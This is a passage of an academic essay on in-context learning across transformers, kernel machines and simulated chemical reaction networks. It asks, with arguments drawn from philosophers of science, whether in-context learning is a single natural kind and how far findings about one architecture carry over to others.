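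The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs at some combinations of $N$ and $D$, then predicted the outputs at others. They repeated this for 72 cases, varying the width of the networks and the size of the prompts and tasks. The fit was close in regression, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.97 for the urns, and agreement averaged 0.92 in classification. The computed weight $w$ also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with a measure of how close the network was to each predictor, although they had not fitted the formula to that measure. They didn't examine the networks' weights, but they needed the outputs of trained networks to set the three constants, so the method can't yet predict the outputs of a new kind of network from its training data alone.

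Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the step at which the two predictors have equal weight:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The formula predicts that $N^*$ grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The experimental results matched this, except that the last two networks to switch did so later than predicted. Even with many tasks, the networks kept moving slowly toward memorization, which contradicts Raventós and colleagues' claim that above their threshold more training only improves generalization. Wurgaft and colleagues allow that $N^*$ could approach infinity when the two predictors give nearly the same answers, so it is still unclear whether any number of tasks makes generalization permanent.

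The constants in the formula depend on the network. Wider feedforward layers led to more memorization, which appeared as a smaller $\beta$. But Singh and colleagues had found that networks with wider embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) kept their in-context learning for longer, so no simple law relates size to memorization. The formula has no term for attention, but Wurgaft and colleagues tested only transformers.

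### The same pattern without circuits

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found the same order of events in kernel regression, a much simpler learner. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar training inputs, using a measure of similarity chosen in advance. Here each input is an entire regression prompt. The method never changes how it represents a prompt, so no circuits form and no heads compete.

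As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression learns polynomials of increasing degree in the numbers that make up the prompt. At first it answers every query with the average of the training tasks. Next it learns terms of degree three, which bring it close to ridge regression and let it handle new tasks. (One step of gradient descent also has degree three, because each of its terms multiplies a label, an input and the new input.) With still more prompts, it learns higher-degree terms that pull its answers toward the nearest training task, and its error on new tasks rises again. Turnbull and Simon's predictions fit experiments with up to 50,000 prompts, and Turnbull and Simon extended the curve to a trillion prompts by calculation.

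On this account, a learner that generalizes to new tasks has not finished fitting its training tasks. This also changes the law about task diversity. The degree-three solution depends on the mean and covariance of the training tasks. To memorize the tasks, a learner also needs higher-order statistics, which describe how the set departs from a Gaussian distribution. Turnbull and Simon removed these statistics from the training tasks without changing the number of tasks, and transformers took much longer to memorize them. The number of tasks may therefore matter mainly because a larger random sample looks more Gaussian. This explanation applies to tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and tasks based on Markov chains or urns would need a different version.

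Some in-context learners cannot show the decline. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention can't express the memorizing solution for these regression problems, however long it trains.

### Matching without attention in a chemical network

The in-context learner least like a transformer is a simulated mixture of chemicals. In *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026) trained simulated reaction networks on a matching task. Each prompt contains several items, each a short list of numbers, followed by a query that repeats one of them, and the network has to indicate which. The numbers in the prompt set the rates at which chemical species turn into one another, and a linear readout converts the settled concentrations into a score for each item. With five species and four items, accuracy on items from classes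 not in training reached nearly 100% and, in typical training curves, did not later decline.

The whole prompt acts on the reactions at once, so the system never compares the query with one item at a time. Floyd and colleagues call this mechanism subspace projection. Training adjusts a set of vectors so that all prompts in which the query matches a given item lead to a recognizable mix of concentrations.

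The smallest case shows what this takes. With two species, two single-number items and a prompt $z = (z_1, z_2, z_q)$, the settled concentrations satisfy

$$\frac{C_A}{C_B} = e^{(a-b)\cdot z},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. Suppose the more plentiful species is to indicate the match. In both $(3, 1, 3)$ and $(-3, -1, -3)$ the query matches the first item, but changing all the signs turns the ratio upside down, so the network has to get one of the two wrong. Accuracy in the simulations stuck at about 50%. A third species adds four more reactions, and each concentration then depends on a sum of several exponentials, which is enough to solve the task. By Floyd and colleagues' count, the task needs about 12 adjustable numbers. Two species provide six and three provide 18.

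Only some of the generalizations that hold for transformers also held for the chemical networks. When training used few classes with little variation, the networks memorized them and failed on new ones, as the diversity law predicts. But with only 250 training examples, adding classes did not improve accuracy on new classes, and it lowered accuracy on unseen examples of the familiar ones. Longer prompts didn't help either, because only one item is relevant to the query and each further item is a distractor. Accuracy tended to fall once there were more items than chemical species.

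This result adds to the kinds of systems that can learn in context, but only on a narrow task. Because the query is an exact copy, the result shows that the networks can match patterns from unfamiliar classes, but not that they can learn a rule. The chemistry was simulated, and a standard optimizer trained the networks on a computer.

### Sorting the laws

| Candidate law | Where researchers found it | Status |
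|---|---|---|
| Useful context lowers the loss | Every in-context learner | True by definition |
| Gains from demonstrations level off | 13 architectures, at trained prompt lengths | Follows from near-optimal prediction |
| Few training tasks lead to memorizing, many to generalizing | Transformers and, in part, chemical networks; kernel machines suggest a refinement | Depends on how the system learns and on the amount of data |
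| Bursty data with many rare classes favor in-context learning | Transformers for both properties; other architectures for burstiness | Direction widely shared, strength depends on architecture |
| The ability fades with further training | Transformers and kernel machines | Fails if the system can't memorize or has nothing to memorize |

Under Lampinen and colleagues' broad definition, a model learns in context only if context lowers its loss. Behrouz and colleagues define in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, whatever its architecture. The claim that in-context learners benefit from context is true by definition in both cases, so we can't use it to predict anything about a new system.

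A second group holds for any near-optimal predictor on the task. For example, gains level off, the influence of the prior shrinks, and a demonstration that fits two tasks equally well is useless. These laws are substantive because in-context learners can violate them. Many of the networks Lee and colleagues tested learned in context but violated the first law on long prompts. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a restricted setting, adjusting a model's parameters to the context gives the same predictions as routing information through a fixed model, because both are equivalent to a form of ridge regression. The proof requires squared loss, a linear output and fixed features, which rules out most language models.

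The remaining laws depend on mechanism. Some depend on the architecture, such as those about what happens on very long prompts or how much burstiness a network needs. The laws about task diversity and fading depend on the training process, because they require a learner that can represent both a memorizing solution and a simpler one, and that reaches the simpler one first. They don't follow from optimality, since the best predictor for the training data memorizes however many tasks there are. They also don't depend on a particular circuit, since kernel machines have none.

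The middle group of generalizations justifies calling in-context learning one kind of thing, in a limited sense. Its laws are substantial and hold across very different systems, and there is reason to expect them to hold in new ones. If we know that a new architecture solves regression prompts nearly as well as possible, we can predict its errors from ridge regression without examining its internals. But the same laws hold for a handwritten ridge regression program. They apply to near-optimal predictors in general, and to an in-context learner only on prompts where it comes close to the optimum. We also can't predict much from them until we know the tasks and the prior, so we can't tell how quickly a system's gains will level off just from knowing that it learns in context.

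Shared training pressure explains this group much as natural selection explains similar traits in unrelated animals. Lee and colleagues trained 13 architectures on the same problems with the same loss, and the successful ones made similar predictions. Even the chemical networks were optimized to reduce loss. Block expected selection to produce mostly shallow similarities, which fits this case, since the systems make similar predictions in very different ways.

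The same pressure does not explain why trained systems can handle new tasks. In the experiments on fading, models lost that ability as training continued to lower the loss. A better explanation is the common tendency to learn simple solutions first, which resembles Block's other source of similarity, limits on how a job can be done. But researchers measure simplicity in different ways. Turnbull and Simon treat a simple solution as a polynomial of low degree, Wurgaft and colleagues treat it as one that compresses to a small file, and Singh and colleagues infer from the effect of their penalty that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorizing does. All three measures favor the generalizing solution in the systems where researchers applied them. If they favored different solutions in another architecture, we would not know which to expect first.

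## Keep the category, split it, or define it at another level

Some findings about in-context learning hold across very different systems, while others don't carry over even from one transformer to another. Researchers could still keep "in-context learner" as a category, or they could split it, drop it or define it more abstractly. Philosophers have argued for each of these responses about other categories, such as eyes, species, memory and concepts. Of the texts used below, only the one by Behrouz and colleagues is about in-context learning. Applying the others to it is an extrapolation, and the philosophers who wrote them might not accept the results.

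### Functional kinds that earn their place in explanations

Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, defends functional categories against Kim and Shapiro. His main example comes from vision. Horseshoe crabs and mammals both have lateral inhibition, in which a strongly stimulated receptor dampens the signals of its neighbors. This sharpens edges. On the standard account it also produces Mach bands, illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a brightness gradient, in both kinds of animal. But the wiring is very different. The crab has a near-random tangle of nerve fibers, while the mammal has orderly layers of specialized cells that use a different neurotransmitter. Engineers have also built silicon retinas with lateral inhibition and no neurotransmitters at all. So a substantive effect can carry over between mechanisms that biologists classify separately. (Weiskopf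 notes that the standard account of Mach bands may be wrong, but lateral inhibition itself would still have several realizers.)

He concedes, however, that few generalizations are likely to hold for every member of such a category, and he doesn't rest his case on laws. He thinks a functional category becomes a kind by being a building block in successful models of how creatures do things. One example is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a regular rhythm and helps explain how lampreys swim and how lobsters digest food. In simulations that Weiskopf cites, more than 450,000 versions of a three-neuron network produced the right rhythm for the lobster. When researchers replaced one of the living neurons with an electronic one in another experiment, the network could still produce its usual pattern. A category's "kind score" depends on its importance in such models and on how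 many types of creature the models fit.

Induction would do well on this test. It helps explain how networks copy text, pick up the labels in a prompt and predict the next state of a Markov chain. The same component appears in models of transformers and of Mamba. Akyürek and colleagues also added it to two recurrent networks that lacked it, which improved their performance.

In-context learning as a whole fits less well, because researchers usually want to explain it, not use it to explain something else. It can help explain the behavior of a larger system, though. For example, Wang and colleagues explained how a frozen network gets better at choosing between slot machines by proposing that training had given it a second learning procedure, which runs on its inputs. This explanation doesn't depend on which circuit carries out the procedure.

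The weakness of Weiskopf's approach is that a category can be useful in many explanations without giving much reason to extend a new finding from one member to the next. Buckner (2015), in *Functional kinds*, argues that treating functional properties as independent kinds makes an explanation less useful for answering questions about what would happen if things were different. The order of demonstrations raises such a question. In the two-pair regression example, reversing the demonstrations raised the prediction of textbook online descent and lowered Mamba's. A model that contains only a box labeled "in-context learner" can't predict either change. Buckner recognizes that functionalists may be tempted to reply that such questions fall outside the modeler's aims, and warns that this attitude is bad for scientific disagreement. The reply would be poor here anyway, since anyone who writes prompts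 has a reason to care about order.

A stricter definition might help. In *Social Kinds*, Guala proposes "multi-functional" kinds to explain how social scientists can draw inferences across historically unrelated societies, and holds that these kinds can support non-trivial generalizations despite multiple realization. A comparable category in machine learning might require a system to recall pairs, fit a regression rule and learn swapped labels. Passing one of these tests is weak evidence about the others, so researchers could infer more about a system that passed all three. But the category would exclude many systems that now count as in-context learners, including the chemical networks, which have only been shown to match patterns.

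### Property clusters with a common cause

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, starts from a problem he finds in John Locke that closely resembles Kim's problem with jade. Findings about some samples of a substance extend to others only if the samples are likely to share a microstructure. Boyd concludes that categories for induction and explanation have to fit the causal structure of the world. The definition of "gene" should therefore contain little convention, though the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary.

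Such categories don't need strict definitions, though. Boyd describes *homeostatic property clusters*, each made up of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause this. His main example is biological species. Members of a species share many features of body and behavior, though not every member has all of them, and interbreeding helps keep those features together. Some populations are partway between two species. Boyd argues that a definition that assigned each of them to one species would be misleading, because new species arise through such populations.

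For in-context learning, the cluster might include improving with demonstrations, handling unfamiliar tasks and following changed labels. The candidate cause is training on diverse sequences in which earlier items help predict later ones. There is good evidence that such training matters. Researchers have used it to produce in-context learning in many architectures, while networks trained on only a few tasks tended to memorize those tasks rather than learn in context.

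The cluster view also handles borderline cases well. Some of Gibson and colleagues' transformers first generalized to new Markov chains and later memorized the training chains. They lost part of the cluster gradually, so we don't need to name the training step at which they stopped being in-context learners. The view can also explain why some properties usually occur together even though different components produce them. Copying and adapting to a task both help predict ordinary text, so models trained on it learn both. When Şahin and colleagues removed the training signal for copying, the token-loss difference got much worse while few-shot accuracy hardly changed. This is what one would expect if copying and task adaptation usually occur together because of the training data.

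But similar training doesn't guarantee similar learners. Near the threshold of 94 chains, networks with the same design and data formed different circuits depending on the random seed. Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks failed to develop in-context learning from data that produced it in a transformer. A learner can also have much of the cluster without the cause. A linear attention layer with weights set by hand, following von Oswald and colleagues' construction, makes nearly the same predictions as a trained layer despite having no training history. Boyd treats how much each property and mechanism counts toward membership as an empirical question, so his account doesn't settle in advance whether the handmade layer belongs.

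### Splitting by mechanism

Psychologists once regarded memory as a single kind. Studies of patients such as Henry Molaison then showed that conscious recall of facts and events depends on structures in the medial temporal lobe, while other forms of memory depend on other structures, so researchers split the category. *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* (Craver, 2004) describes the rule behind this decision as a common assumption in cognitive neuroscience: if each instance of a supposed kind has two or more distinct realizers, scientists must split the kind. Craver explores the limits of the rule by comparing memory with the self. He writes that applying the rule to the self would give each person as many selves as there are realizers, "which is a bit like having no ...".

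Yin and Steinhardt's ablations resemble the evidence about memory, since few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference mostly depended on different heads. The splitting rule would therefore divide in-context learning into at least two categories, which would make it clearer which mechanism a finding applies to. For example, one equation uses batch size and context size to predict when induction heads will form. A researcher who classified it as a finding about "in-context learning" might wrongly apply it to function vectors.

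However, researchers can split a category by mechanism only if they can count mechanisms. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. His target is Boyd's cluster view, which he doubts is free enough of convention to settle scientific disputes about kinds. The argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to divide in-context learning into natural kinds.

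Whether the handmade attention layer and the trained one belong to the same kind depends on which mechanism defines the kind. They do if it is the circuit that produces the answer, but not if it is the process that produced the circuit. The question of whether two mechanisms are of the same type also came up when researchers compared induction in Mamba and in transformers.

Whether two tasks that use function vectors share a mechanism depends on which parts of the model count as the mechanism. Naming capitals and giving antonyms may well share one if it consists only of the heads that produce the vector. But if it also includes the later layers that use the vector, there may be two mechanisms, because those layers have to supply a city for one task and an opposite for the other.

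A defender of splitting can reply that these choices are not arbitrary once we know what the split is for. If the purpose is to erase a stored pair, Mamba and the transformer count as different, because they usually write the pair at different positions. This is a good reply, but it makes the number of mechanisms depend partly on the researcher's purpose, so two researchers with different purposes could correctly divide the same networks in different ways.

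We may not have to choose between a broad category and several narrow ones. Pober (2022) argues in *Reduce Them All* that both can be kinds on the cluster view. Kim's approach suggests identifying human pain with one physical state and dog pain with another, but this doesn't explain what all pains have in common. Pober uses the cluster view to explain it. Similarly, statistical induction heads could form a narrow kind within a broader, looser kind of in-context learners.

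### Doing without the category

The psychologist's term "concept" may be even harder to defend as a single category than "memory". Machery (2009), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, uses it for a body of information about something, stored in long-term memory, that people use by default in most of their higher thinking. He argues that a typical person has at least three such bodies of information about dogs: a prototype (statistics about typical dogs), a set of exemplars (memories of particular dogs) and a theory (causal and functional knowledge). Each can help the person decide whether an animal is a dog, often through its own process.

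Machery offers tentative evidence that these are separate concepts. Between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the pair, accepted both sentences in pairs such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". He suggests that people consult a theory for one sentence and a prototype for the other, though he allows for other explanations.

Prototypes, exemplars and theories are all bodies of knowledge in long-term memory. Machery argues that these shared features are not discoveries about concepts, because psychologists use them to identify concepts. Similarly, the claim that in-context learners benefit from context is not a discovery about them, because researchers use that benefit to identify them.

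Machery's case against the term "concept" is pragmatic; he doesn't argue that there are no concepts. He argues that if a scientific term fails to pick out a natural kind, scientists should drop it unless it clearly does more good than harm. One harm is that the term encourages bad inferences. Psychologists who expected a single theory to cover all concepts treated evidence for exemplars as evidence against prototypes, which is a mistake if people have both.

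A parallel proposal for in-context learning would replace the term with "copying", "task recognition" and "task learning". Some of the research has had the problem Machery describes. Pan and colleagues showed that large models can both recognize tasks and learn new ones from their prompts, but Min and colleagues' earlier finding that random labels did little harm could easily be taken to mean that models don't learn new tasks this way. Machery also wants psychologists to study when each process operates and what happens when two of them conflict. Zhao and colleagues did something like this for language models when they tested prompts in which a similar example had the wrong label.

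Machery's argument for eliminating a category applies only if the narrower categories that would replace it have few scientifically interesting properties in common. Task recognition and task learning share at least the generalizations that hold for near-optimal predictors, such as diminishing returns from extra demonstrations. The narrower categories also have mixed mechanisms. In task learning, for example, small transformers can generalize to new Markov chains by matching earlier states or by pooling statistics into a vector. If mixed mechanisms were enough reason to eliminate "in-context learning", we would have to eliminate "task learning" too.

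Much therefore depends on what counts as scientifically interesting. One premise of Machery's argument, as *Are concepts a natural kind?* (2023) sets it out, is that sets of scientifically relevant properties individuate natural kinds. A researcher who wants to predict accuracy and one who wants to edit circuits will consider different properties relevant. Weiskopf, in separate work on concepts, argues that one can accept several types of concept without eliminating the category. Unlike its replacements, the term "in-context learning" also marks the contrast with changing a model's weights. A developer choosing between adding examples to a prompt and retraining the model needs a term for the first option. On Machery's test, this counts as a benefit of keeping the term, even if the term doesn't pick out a natural kind.

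### One description for every in-context learner

Behrouz and colleagues instead look for a description abstract enough to cover all the mechanisms. They represent a machine learning model as a set of nested optimization problems, or levels, each of which compresses its own stream of data and updates at its own frequency. In a transformer, the feedforward weights stay fixed after training, so their update frequency is zero, while attention responds immediately to each new context, so its frequency is infinite. They then define in-context learning as the characteristic of "having multiple nested levels".

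Each level acts as an associative memory, which links keys to values. A standard piece of algebra shows how attention fits this description. Suppose a memory has stored values $v_i$ under keys $k_i$ and has to return a single number $m$ for a query $q$. If it minimizes the squared error, giving more weight to keys that match the query, the answer is

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \sum_i e^{k_i \cdot q}\,(v_i - m)^2 = \frac{\sum_i e^{k_i \cdot q}\,v_i}{\sum_i e^{k_i \cdot q}}.$$

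The right-hand side is the output of softmax attention. If the stored values are 10 and 2 and the first has three times the weight of the second, the output is $(3 \times 10 + 1 \times 2)/4 = 8$. Attention solves a new problem like this for every query, whereas a recurrent model updates its inner parameters as each pair arrives. Both have to store associations and retrieve them by key, and in this broad sense transformers and Mamba both do induction.

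Behrouz and colleagues then apply the same description to training. They treat an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, as an associative memory that compresses gradients instead of tokens. This description helped them design new optimizers and a model called Hope, and they report promising results on language modeling, few-shot generalization and long-context tasks.

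Associative memory is a less useful category for extending findings, because it covers so much. Even if an optimizer and a language model reading a prompt are both associative memories, that is no reason to expect a finding about the order of demonstrations to hold for gradients. The limit on what a fixed-size memory can store would carry over, but it isn't specific to learning. This is the same difficulty as in Shapiro's dilemma.

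We could restrict the description to memories that operate while the trained weights stay fixed. This would restore the usual contrast between prompting and training, and it would work well for recall and regression. It would explain less about the prompt that pairs countries with capitals, because the fact that both levels are memories doesn't explain how the fast one selects something that the slow one stored. The chemical networks also fit awkwardly, since they don't store pairs for later retrieval.

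### Why implementation still matters

*Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) argues that even if in-context learning has many realizers, it doesn't follow that a theory of it can ignore circuits. The paper separates two claims that philosophers often treat as one. *Ontological autonomy* means that we can't identify a psychological kind with any single physical kind. *Methodological autonomy* means that researchers can and must study the mind without studying its implementation. The paper accepts that multiple realization supports ontological autonomy but denies that it supports methodological autonomy.

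They illustrate the difference with chess, which people can play with ordinary pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. Someone who already knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pawns. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from the shapes, because the pieces in the front row all look alike, which suggests that they all move alike. Cognitive scientists don't know the rules of the mind in advance, so they are like the second person, as are researchers studying trained networks.

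McGrath and Russin argue that both sides of the older debate mistakenly assumed that multiple realization makes implementation irrelevant. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were at best implementations of symbolic systems, and concluded that psychologists could ignore them. Bechtel and Mundale showed that neuroscience had been relevant to psychology, and took this as evidence against multiple realization. Neither conclusion follows without that assumption.

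McGrath and Russin also answer Bechtel and Mundale's suggestion that different creatures share the same brain areas. To say that an artificial network shares a brain area with a person, we would have to define the area entirely by its function. The area itself would then have several realizers, so the problem would only move down a level. McGrath and Russin are writing about human cognition, but the same problem arises when researchers say that Mamba does induction. They have to define induction by its function, and it then has at least two realizers.

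Studying the second realizer still taught researchers that induction doesn't require two layers. McGrath and Russin expect such results to be common, because theorists rarely specify a mental function completely before looking for its implementation. The implementation can then differ from what theorists expected and lead them to revise the theory.

Their conclusion removes one argument for ignoring lower-level details but, as they acknowledge, doesn't show that every theory needs them. Raventós and colleagues, for example, found the effect of task diversity in regression without tracing any circuit.

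### Where to extend a finding from one transformer

The five positions suggest different policies for extending a finding about in-context learning beyond the single transformer in which it was made. None of the texts states such a policy for in-context learning, so the table's entries are inferences from their general arguments.

| Position | Where to extend the finding |
|---|---|
| Functional kinds | To systems that the same functional model explains, after testing the model there |
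| Property clusters | To systems with similar training, while expecting exceptions |
| Splitting | To systems with the same circuit |
| Elimination | To systems that carry out the same narrower process, but never just because they learn in context |
| Associative memory | To all in-context learners, if the finding follows from storing and retrieving associations |

McGrath and Russin's argument gives the researcher a reason to examine the circuit, whichever of these policies seems best.

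We can check the simplest policies against cases in which later experiments have already supplied the answer.

| Finding | What happened elsewhere | Extend to all in-context learners | Extend to similar training | Extend to the same circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token-loss difference rises abruptly in transformers | It also rose abruptly in most other architectures | Mostly right | Mostly right | Too cautious |
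| Pythia models copy the most similar example | Qwen3 models, trained on other data, applied the definitions | Wrong | Right to hold back | Right to hold back |
| A network trained on 94 Markov chains forms an induction head early | Some networks with the same design and data had not formed one after 50,000 steps | Wrong | Wrong | Right to hold back |
| A circuit that pools the context into a task vector only memorizes | The same type of circuit generalized after training on more chains | Wrong | Right to hold back | Wrong |

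This section includes these cases because they separate the policies, so the number of successes in each column means little. They do show that neither training nor circuitry is a safe guide alone. A researcher who knew only the training data would have been wrong about the networks near the threshold, and one who knew only the circuit type would have been wrong about whether the circuit generalizes.

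The most cautious policy is to extend no finding to a new case without a new test. Researchers who followed it would have avoided every error in the table, but they would also have had no reason to expect the abrupt rise in a new architecture. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how long the test takes. Shuffling the demonstrations in a prompt and running a model again takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to assume that a finding about order carries over instead of testing it. Singh and colleagues had to train networks for up to 50 million steps to find out whether in-context learning fades, and few researchers will repeat that for every new design.
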